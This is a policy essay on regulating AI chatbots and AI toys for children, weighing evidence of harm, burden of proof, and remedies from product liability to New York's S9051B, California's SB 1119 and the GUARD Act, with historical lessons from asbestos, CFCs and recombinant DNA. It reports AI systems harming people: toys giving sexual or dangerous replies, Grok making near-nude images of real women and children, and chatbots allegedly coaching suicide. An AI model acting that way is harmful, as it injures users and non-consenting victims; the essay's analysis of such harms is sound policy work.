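A test that finds no bad answers would not prove that a toy is safe. If testers asked 300 representative questions and got no bad answers, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a child who spoke to the toy 50 times a day would hear a bad answer every two days on average.

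A toy's behaviour can also change after the test. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. By May 2026, FoloToy was selling the bear on its website again and still advertising a GPT feature. A parent can learn little about the current bear from a test of last year's, and a regulator who relied on testing would have to repeat it after every significant update.

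Much less is known about damage to a child's development, the harm that would best justify a halt. JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors and chatbots as limited, and most of the studies it could draw on involve adolescents who type, not toddlers who talk to an AI teddy bear. The adult trials don't show how a small child would be affected, because an adult who becomes attached to a warm chatbot already knows how friendship works, while a small child is still learning. This could make the effect on the child much worse, or it could make no difference if she treats the bear like her other toys.

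There may also be benefits. The Miami Herald mentions a study in which AI chatbots helped elementary-school children learn English. To measure both harms and benefits, researchers would have to give some families an AI toy and others an ordinary one, then observe for several years how the children speak, play and make friends.

### Sexual images of real people

The evidence of harm is much clearer when people use AI to make sexual images of someone without her consent. In early January 2026, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women to make them look nearly naked, and the results appeared publicly on the site. Some of the images showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X later restricted the feature.

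Establishing harm from the sexual images made with Grok didn't require a trial, because the violation lies in making and publishing them, and the images themselves are the evidence. The knowledge condition is therefore easy to meet, even if a regulator insists on a scientist's standard of proof. Researchers studying loneliness, by contrast, have to work out how a user would have felt without the chatbot. The victims of the images didn't have to use Grok to be harmed, so the argument that users accept the risks of a product they choose doesn't apply.

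Knowing how many people such images affect is still useful, mainly for deciding how much to spend on enforcement. Mengesha and colleagues give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm so common that population surveys can measure it better than incident reports. Strong evidence of harm also doesn't determine how broad the remedy should be, because a company can stop its chatbot from undressing people in photographs without changing the rest of the product.

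### Strength of evidence and reversibility

The harms below run roughly from the best established to the least.

| Harm | Evidence | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Very strong | Hard, because copies spread |
| Sexual or dangerous replies from AI toys | Strong that they occur, little on how often children hear or follow them | The software is easy to correct, an injury may not be |
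| Attachment to warm chatbots | Fairly strong over four weeks, weak for lasting dependence | Unknown |
| Suicide and psychosis | Detailed cases and a plausible mechanism, but no reliable rate | Death is irreversible, and psychosis can have lasting effects |
| Weaker learning | Gains and losses, depending on use | Usually possible to make up, at a cost in time |
| Greater loneliness among adults | Mixed, with small average effects | Probably reversible in part, since it eased when people stopped using AI |
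| Damage to small children's development | Almost none | Possibly permanent |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Someone who gives more weight to the transcripts in the Setzer and Raine cases could put suicide second, because the messages come from real users in danger rather than testers. But the transcripts are evidence about particular conversations, and a decision to halt a product for everyone also depends on how common such conversations are and how many people the product helps.

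Failing to prevent a harm is worse when the harm is irreversible, so a regulator can act on a lower probability of it. This argument applies most clearly to small children's development, where the evidence is weakest but most families would lose only a talking toy if a halt proved mistaken. It applies less clearly to suicide, because if chatbots also prevent some suicides, a mistaken halt could lead to deaths.

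## How the law sets the burden of proof and the size of the remedy

When the evidence about a product is this incomplete, the outcome of a dispute often depends on who has to prove what. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The side with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence is still inconclusive at the end. A law can put one burden on the company and the other on the government, as California's new chatbot law roughly does.

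### Approval before sale and sale until shown unsafe

In the United States, a company with a new medicine must both produce the evidence and prove its case. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people, and pays for trials that usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands. The FDA approves the drug only if the company shows that it is safe for its intended use and supplies "substantial evidence" that it works. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to show that it is harmful.

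A company does not need such permission to sell a new toaster. It must meet any existing safety standards, and makers of children's products must also have a laboratory test their products for listed hazards such as lead. But if no standard covers the danger, the product can go on sale and stay there unless the government collects the injury reports, finds the cause and proves the case for a ban.

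Suppose companies develop 100 AI toys, and studies find that ten are safe and ten are harmful but are inconclusive about the other 80. A law that requires proof of safety before sale would let shops sell ten of the toys, while a law that allows sale until a toy is shown to be unsafe would let them sell 90. Whether shops can sell the 80 undecided toys depends only on which side has the burden of proof.

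The better default depends on how many of the undecided toys are harmful. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm counts as a loss of 10 and a missed harm as a loss of 40. If 8 of the 80 toys are harmful, selling them all results in a loss of 320 from missed harms, while keeping them all off the market results in a loss of 720 from false alarms. If 20 are harmful, the loss is 800 from selling them and 600 from keeping them off the market, so requiring approval becomes the better default. The losses are equal when 16 toys, or 20 percent, are harmful, which is also the threshold for restricting a single toy.

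The default also affects how much evidence is produced. A company that is free to sell has little reason to pay for a study of whether its chatbot makes children withdrawn, because a bad result could turn up in a lawsuit. If the company needs approval, it has a strong reason to pay for studies, but also a reason to design them to favor its product. The FDA limits this bias by discussing the design of major trials in advance and checking the data itself. Who gathers the evidence matters more than usual for chatbots, because the company holds the conversations and outside researchers can see few of them without its cooperation.

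Copying the rules for medicines would still be awkward. A trial of a blood pressure drug has an obvious measure of success, whereas nobody has agreed on what a companion chatbot would have to achieve. A trial of a few thousand people could also miss rare harms. A pill keeps the same formula after approval, but a company may update a chatbot every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial.

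### The European tests

In its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000), the European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected a general rule that products be banned until someone proves them safe, though people often describe Europe that way. European law already required approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, the Commission wrote, governments might put the burden of proof on the producer, but only case by case.

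The communication lets officials invoke precaution when a scientific assessment finds grounds for concern but leaves the risk uncertain. The measure they choose must be proportionate to the level of protection they want and must not aim at zero risk. It must also be non-discriminatory and consistent with measures in similar situations. Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, including non-financial ones. They must review the measure as the science develops, and they may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

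By consistency, the Commission meant that governments should treat like risks alike, which is different from Steel's requirement that a rule not forbid its own remedy. A halt on chatbot bears does fairly badly on that test if a six-year-old can talk to the same model on a tablet. A government could answer that children get more attached to a cuddly bear than to a screen, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it. On proportionality, the communication is more open to halts than American law is. The Commission accepted that a total ban may be the only possible answer to some risks, but warned that a ban would not be proportionate to all of them.

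Two product laws apply this approach to consumer products. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows companies to sell only safe products and requires authorities to take due account of the precautionary principle. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and keep the analysis on file, but it doesn't need permission to sell. The manufacturer therefore carries the burden of production, but the authorities generally still have to justify a withdrawal.

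The regulation also helps settle whether precaution covers more than physical injury. Its introductory recitals cite the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and mention the risk that connected products pose to children's mental health. Recitals guide courts but create no duties by themselves. The regulation also applies less clearly to a chatbot with no physical form than to a talking toy.

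Under the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, a manufacturer will have to assess any risk to children's mental health, as well as the usual chemical and mechanical hazards, before selling a digital toy. These rules apply only from August 2030. Until then, a 2009 directive remains in force, under which authorities should also consider precaution when they act against a toy. The new duty is welcome, but there is no accepted test for whether a talking toy harms a child's mental health. Without one, a manufacturer could comply by keeping a few reassuring paragraphs on file.

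### The American test and the asbestos case

The Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, ban a product that presents an "unreasonable risk of injury", but only if the agency also finds that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. It must also find that the ban's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that the ban is the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk. If a company challenges the ban, the agency must support these findings with substantial evidence.

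An AI toy would be hard to ban under this test. The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A toy that tells a child how to light matches could pose such a risk, but one that leaves a child less interested in other children probably would not. A manufacturer would also argue that a standard requiring content filters is feasible, and the agency would have to show that filters don't work well enough.

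Courts have taken such requirements seriously. In 1982 the agency banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde, and in 1983 a federal appeals court struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The agency had estimated the cancer risk largely from one experiment on rats, and had measured the gas mostly in homes whose occupants had already complained. The court thought neither could support a precise estimate for ordinary homes. A chatbot ban based on lawsuits and news reports would face the same problem, because those are also a sample of complaints.

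The same court decided the best-known case, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, in 1991. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. At the time, the Act also required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure from a list that ranged from warning labels to a total ban. The court overturned most of the ban, even though nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer.

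The EPA's main mistake was to compare a ban only with doing nothing, without working out what milder options would cost and achieve. The court said it should have considered each option in turn, starting with the least burdensome. The judges also found some of the costs absurd. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives in 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million per life. The agency had also not properly examined the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might stop a car less well.

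The demand for a comparison seems right, because a regulator that considers only a ban and inaction will tend to favour a ban whenever the harm is serious. But requiring a full calculation for every option gives the product's makers a great advantage, since they can appeal over any missing number. If a ban on asbestos could fail this way, a ban based on what a toy might do to a child's development would have almost no chance. Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording from the chemicals law in 2016, and the EPA banned the remaining imports and uses of the main type of asbestos in 2024. The Consumer Product Safety Act still contains similar wording.

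These tests bind agencies, but a legislature can halt a product without making any of the findings. California's SB 867 needed only the legislature's votes and the governor's signature. The same halt could be lawful from a state legislature and unlawful from the federal safety agency, which may help explain why legislatures acted first. Free speech protections are the main limit on legislatures. Otherwise, legislators don't have to compare a halt with milder options, so that comparison has to come from public debate.

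### Remedies for chatbots, from mild to severe

American lawmakers and courts have responded to similar harms with very different remedies. The table starts with the one that interferes least with the product.

| Measure | What happens to the product | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | It stays on sale, and the company pays for harm | The injured person shows that a defect caused the harm |
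| States' suits against OpenAI | It stays on sale, with penalties and any changes a court orders | The state shows that the company broke consumer protection law |
| California's SB 1119 | Children get time limits and other safeguards | The company assesses the risks, and the state shows a violation |
| New York's S9051B | Minors lose twelve kinds of feature | The company establishes who is an adult, and the state shows a violation |
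| GUARD Act (a bill) | Minors lose companion chatbots | The government shows that the company supplied one to a minor |

#### Product liability

The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer used much the same legal theories, which the technology policy group Public Knowledge sets out in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. They claimed that the chatbots were defectively designed, and that the companies failed to warn of known dangers and negligently released the chatbots without adequate safeguards. Public Knowledge notes that it is unsettled whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protects what a chatbot writes, but the group thinks it does not.

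Liability is almost inherently proportionate, because the company pays for harm that someone has proved and everyone else keeps the product. It also gives companies a reason to make their chatbots safer without prescribing how. But it works badly when a product raises many people's risk by a small amount. In the earlier invented case, 1,100 users and 1,000 similar non-users die by suicide. If the chatbot prevents no deaths, it causes about 100 of the 1,100, or 9 percent. A civil court asks whether the product *more likely than not* caused a particular death, so on the statistics alone all 1,100 families would lose.

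In general, if users die at *r* times the rate of similar non-users, the share of their deaths due to the product is

(*r* − 1) ÷ *r*,

which is more than half only when *r* is above 2. Transcripts can win an individual case where statistics can't. No transcript will show that a chatbot made someone slightly lonelier, though, and a person who has never used one has no defective product to sue over. Liability therefore deals with the gravest harms and leaves most social costs alone.

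A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would shift part of the burden of persuasion to developers. As Public Knowledge describes it, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. This makes sense where only the developer knows what designs it tried. It is harder on developers who release a model for anyone to adapt, because they can't know what others will do with it.

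#### The states' suits against OpenAI

In October 2026 at least eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Idaho, sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claims that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Florida's suit, filed in June, also claimed negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

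A state that sues OpenAI for deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT raised the suicide rate, which nobody can yet do. It can instead show that OpenAI's public statements about testing didn't match what the company did, and internal documents could settle that. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). If the states prove their claims, that seems a fair remedy, since it would correct the company's conduct and let adults keep using the chatbot.

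The suits may also target a product that has since changed. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer a safe one for teenagers.

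#### California's SB 1119

SB 1119, the law with chatbot time limits that Newsom signed alongside the toy halt, makes companies gather much of the evidence. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a companion chatbot or substantially changes one, and must take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. Independent auditors check compliance every two years, starting by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. No official has to approve the chatbot, so a company can still sell it when the evidence is inconclusive.

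By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. It must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but when the threat is imminent, it may instead connect the child directly to a crisis line, an exception Lecher's report leaves out.

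SB 1119 applies the default for medicines to one use of chatbots. A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless its maker designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. This is sensible because a company that offers treatment is making a claim that a trial can test, and a child who relies on bad treatment may go without good treatment.

SB 1119 probably fits the evidence better than any other law passed so far. Nobody has shown that harm begins after two hours, but parents can raise the limit, so a wrong guess does little damage. The penalties are moderate, at up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law's weakness is that it counts psychological harm only if the harm is severe and a "reasonable child" would suffer it. A company could argue that this excludes a chatbot that hurts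 only children who are already depressed, the group most people are worried about.

According to the bill history from CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of such harm to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. The enacted law includes neither provision. A general duty could have covered dangers that no legislator had listed, but companies would have had to guess what a court would find unreasonable.

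#### New York's S9051B

New York's law, in force from January 1, 2027, requires no such assessment and forbids features outright. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve categories, including helping with suicide or self-harm, sexually explicit material and encouraging secrecy. Others are flattery, personal opinions, any suggestion that the chatbot is a human character, and the use of personal details that a minor gave in an earlier session. The attorney general is to define one category by regulation.

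The state doesn't have to show that a feature harmed anyone. A company has to treat each user as a minor and leave the features off until it has established that she is an adult. If it never did, the state doesn't have to show that she was a child.

Some of the twelve categories fit the threat much better than others. The ban on coaching minors in self-harm is easy to justify, since the harm is grave and the ban removes nothing of value. The bans on simulated friendship have some support in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer chatbots increased attachment, though only among adults. But the rule on human characters seems to forbid a chatbot from playing Napoleon in a history lesson, and the rule on memory could stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. Narrower wording would have avoided these losses.

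Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. This vagueness is more serious because penalties run to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by child, conversation or message. If they are counted by message, a thousand complimentary messages could cost a company $25 million. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a court could also order a company to shut the chatbot down. A cautious company might refuse to serve minors in New York, which would turn the limit on features into a halt for those users.

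#### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots nationwide for anyone under 18. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports that Hawley then demanded a full Senate vote.

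It is still a bill. In June the House passed a different package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that some senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some of them covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors must start again.

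The criminal penalties are easy to defend, since they target conduct that no teenager benefits from. The ban on companions is harder to justify for all minors, because it treats a 17-year-old like a 7-year-old and SB 1119 offers a milder alternative that is still untested. An agency with this record would lose under the reasoning in the asbestos case. Congress isn't bound by that reasoning, but it would do well to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, perhaps by starting with a ban for younger children and waiting to see how California's safeguards perform.

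The wording of the test can matter as much as the remedy. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Newsom vetoed, applied only to chatbots "foreseeably capable" of the listed harms. But a language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough. A company could rarely be sure that its chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply, so it might have been impossible for any chatbot to qualify for the bill's exception for safe products.

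### Whether "chatbot" is too loose a category to ban

In *Government Has a Choice*, a post opposing a Canadian ban on AI chatbots for children, the law professor Michael Geist argues that lawmakers can't sensibly define what such a ban would cover, because "AI chatbot" is not an established regulatory category. A definition limited to products like ChatGPT would miss the same models inside other companies' apps, while a broad one would cover Google's search summaries, Microsoft's office software and features built into Apple's devices. He prefers a transparency law, stronger privacy rules and an enforceable duty to act responsibly, and wants chatbots to behave differently for a 10-year-old than for a 16-year-old.

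New York's drafting history supports his point. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier version covered homework tools, coding assistants and customer service bots. The final law exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Most general assistants can talk about anything, so they remain covered.

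One reply is that a law can define a product by what it does. A rule against simulating romantic interest in a child doesn't need a precise definition of a chatbot, because it wouldn't affect a spreadsheet assistant that never does this. This reply supports limits on features better than it supports bans. A ban removes every product that fits its definition, so an overly broad definition removes harmless products too. Physical toys are the easiest case, since a shop can tell a talking bear from an office program.

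Another reply is that companies help blur the boundary. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A legislator who hears that no definition will work should therefore ask who is making that claim. But the lobbying doesn't make Geist wrong. He also wants enforceable rules, and a badly drawn boundary would still hurt the pupil who loses a reading tool.

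Public Knowledge worries that bans for minors may relieve companies of responsibility for making their chatbots safer. Under the GUARD Act as introduced, it argues, a company could leave its chatbot as dangerous as before so long as children couldn't use it. It also warns that strict liability for developers would hurt small teams that publish open models, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat the occasional lawsuit as a nuisance. Ambrose (ITIF) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that, with nearly 100 state bills introduced, companies may soon face a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects children poorly.

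The warning about adults is fair, since the reports of delusions concern adults as well as teenagers. But a ban for children doesn't prevent a legislature from also requiring crisis protocols for everyone, which California already does. The warning about small developers is a reason to look at who controls the product. When a toy bear gave bad answers, OpenAI could suspend its maker's access to the model. Someone who has published a model for free download can't do that, so it makes sense to put more of the duty on the company that turns the model into a toy. Small companies can still build dangerous products, so it seems about right that California exempts them from the audit but not from the safeguards.

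### What a well-made moratorium needs

International trade law offers a rough template for a good moratorium, although its rules don't govern state laws on toys. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may restrict imports provisionally when the science is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case on this point in 1999. It had required exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit, and after four years it had neither gathered the relevant evidence nor reviewed the rule.

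A halt on sales should let researchers give the product to volunteers under supervision, but require them to stop if children are harmed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² children in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 400 children with an AI toy and 400 with an ordinary one, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 in each group. A trial with a few hundred families could therefore find a large effect on development but could not rule out a small one.

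Such a study would take three and a half years if recruitment lasts a year, the children use the toys for two years, and the analysis takes six months. In a four-year moratorium, it would have to start within the first six months, so the law should include the funding and the plan from the beginning. Research access is easy to lose in negotiations. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* called for a process for qualified researchers, but the enacted law has none.

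No study can prove that a product never does harm, so a legislature that halts a product "until proven safe" has not set a usable condition for lifting the halt. It could instead name a harm in advance and say how much of it is tolerable. For example, AI toys could return once a trial has ruled out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations in children's social development. With 1,600 children in each group, the margin of error is about 0.07 either way, so a harmless toy would usually pass. With 400 in each group, the margin is 0.14, and even a toy with no measured effect would fail. Choosing 0.1 is a moral judgment about how much risk to accept for the sake of a toy, and elected officials should make it openly.

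Companies that want to sell the toys could pay for the trial, as drug companies do, and independent researchers could run it and publish their plan beforehand. Common Sense Media's proposal to keep ChatGPT from teenagers until it is safe would need the same precision, because OpenAI would have to know which failures count, how often they may occur and who does the testing.

A moratorium works better with both an end date and a trigger, such as a passed test, that can lift it sooner. With only a trigger, it can turn into a ban, since a study may fail or nobody may pay for one. But if the toys return in 2031 whatever happens, a manufacturer gains nothing by funding research and may prefer that nobody does any. Having both lets a manufacturer that passes the test return early, which gives it a reason to take part.

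The date also changes how the law treats unclear evidence. Until then, uncertainty is reason enough to keep the product off the market, as with a medicine. Afterwards, the product can be sold despite the uncertainty, as a toaster can, unless the legislature votes to extend the halt. The law should require a public report of the findings some months before the date, so that legislators who want an extension have to explain what they learned and what a few more years of study would add.

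## What past bans and moratoria achieved

Opponents of bans and moratoria often argue that nobody can stop a technology that people want, and that precaution usually turns out to be needless. If either claim is right, even a careful moratorium is of little use. Researchers have checked both claims against history.

### Whether anyone can stop a technology

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that people held back from despite strong reasons to use them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. They cover nuclear power, geoengineering (such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

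Holding back led to large losses in all three cases. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet opponents have stopped even small experiments. Challenge trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that each year, resistance to nuclear power costs $1 billion to $10 billion and causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths.

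Korzekwa thinks social norms account for much of the restraint, especially where enforceable rules backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have been fined and lost its standing in medicine. Regulators also get little credit for approving something good but are blamed if it goes wrong. Scientists have the most influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

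Limiting the use of a technology also slowed its development. Reactors became cheaper until about 1970 as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn. Opponents of geoengineering blocked experiments, which is partly why there is a lack of evidence that it is safe, and they cite that lack as an objection. Harris and Holm feared that precaution would have this effect.

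These cases refute the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology, but they give little reason to stop one. Korzekwa thinks public support for America's nuclear safety rules, for example, is badly mistaken. His main doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies that were halted. A cooler planet might have been worth trillions, but no company could have collected that money. A chatbot company earns subscription revenue from its users, so it has a strong reason to fight a halt.

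The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says that many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. Governments pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

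Some of the examples are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further, and people who choose the more useful product aren't showing restraint. The list also can't show how often such efforts succeed, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. It may also be too short, since unbuilt projects leave few records.

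Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. But the conditions matter less for halting a consumer product. A state that bans chatbot toys only has to keep a physical object out of the shops, and doesn't have to stop anyone from developing language models. Software is much harder to keep from people, because they can download it.

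### Whether precaution is usually needless

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, is the best-known collection of regulatory failures. In all 14 of its case studies, including asbestos and mad cow disease, governments had warnings of harm and did too little. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency addressed the lack of such examples in a second volume in 2013.

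*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for that volume, draws on a literature search and interviews with experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. It identifies 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four books and articles. A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

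| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would have created or did create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the four false alarms, only the one over food irradiation kept something off the market, because American approval was slow. In the others, the government required a warning label on saccharin, encouraged farmers to plant extra maize before a crop disease that did little damage, and vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccinations led to some deaths. The other harms were mainly economic.

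Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but the numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Excluding the 24 cases in which nobody acted, critics took too narrow a view or the dispute was about a trade-off leaves 64. False alarms make up 6 percent of these if all the unsettled risks prove real, and 56 percent if they all prove harmless.

The standard of proof also favours precaution, because a government may act on a suspicion while its critics need high confidence that the product is safe. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the analysis behind the count labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The analysis does list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators consider it generally safe. The Scientific Alliance complained on Cambridge Network that treating genetically modified crops as unsettled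 was more like activism than a defensible view.

The way such lists are compiled is a deeper problem. Suppose that regulators restrict 50 suspect products and allow another 50, and that ten in each group are harmful. A list of regulatory failures will contain the ten harmful products they allowed, while a list of needless scares will contain the 40 harmless products they restricted. Both lists are accurate, but each seems to show that regulators nearly always err in one direction, and neither shows that 20 percent of the products were harmful.

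The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists scares already judged to be unfounded, as its title shows. Missed harms are also easier to see than needless bans, because they leave victims and lawsuits, as asbestos did, whereas few people study a product that nobody makes. However, Hansen and Tickner point to evidence that some companies recruit experts to dismiss real risks as scares. These problems weaken Steel's argument that history favours precaution, because his comparison of errors depends on which ones people recorded.

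The sociologist Allan Mazur used a less biased sample: 31 public controversies about health risks, from a list another researcher had published in 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so treating every warning as true would have been wrong about 40 percent of the time. The sample is small, though, and it covers warnings that became famous, whether or not a halt followed.

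Mazur also found early signs that distinguished valid warnings from false ones. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners, and more often when other health scares weren't in the news. The amount of hype made no difference. By these signs, the trial evidence on attachment to warm chatbots deserves more trust than the warnings about AI toys, which came from a consumer organisation at a time of widespread alarm about chatbots. But a valid warning can lack both signs, as Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT did.

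Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 risks from published lists and drew 100 at random. They found no significant overall difference in how cautious Europe and the United States had been since 1970, despite the famous cases people cite on either side. They measured how strict the rules were but did not assess whether the rules were right. A similar random sample of restrictions, followed up decades later, would come much closer to showing how often precaution is needless.

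### CFC spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled hairspray and deodorant, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss from CFCs. American regulators had a plausible mechanism and a report from the National Academy of Sciences that broadly supported it, and in 1978 they banned CFCs in almost all spray cans, with exceptions such as asthma inhalers.

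The ban on CFCs in spray cans cost consumers little, because manufacturers switched to cheaper hydrocarbon gases, pumps and roll-ons. CFCs did turn out to destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the ban was not enough, because companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and most countries had no similar ban. Governments did not agree to limit CFCs in all uses until the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

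The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These benefits are due mainly to the treaty and only in small part to the earlier American ban. The ban did reduce emissions of gases that last for decades, and industry learned from it that substitutes worked.

The regulators banned an ingredient, so people could still buy hairspray. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a limit on one feature, such as messages that make users feel guilty for leaving.

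### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. There had been no accident, and nobody could estimate the risk. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. The pause had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists respected it.

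The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Researchers developed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as tests and experience proved reassuring. Scientists used the technique to make human insulin in 1978, and patients could get it from 1982.

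The worst fears seem to have been mistaken, so the pause was arguably a false alarm, but it isn't on Hansen and Tickner's list. A list of complaints can easily miss a false alarm that did so little harm. The harm was small because the pause was short, no patient yet depended on the technology, and the people who paused the work also had to settle how it would resume.

### Europe's moratorium on new GM crops

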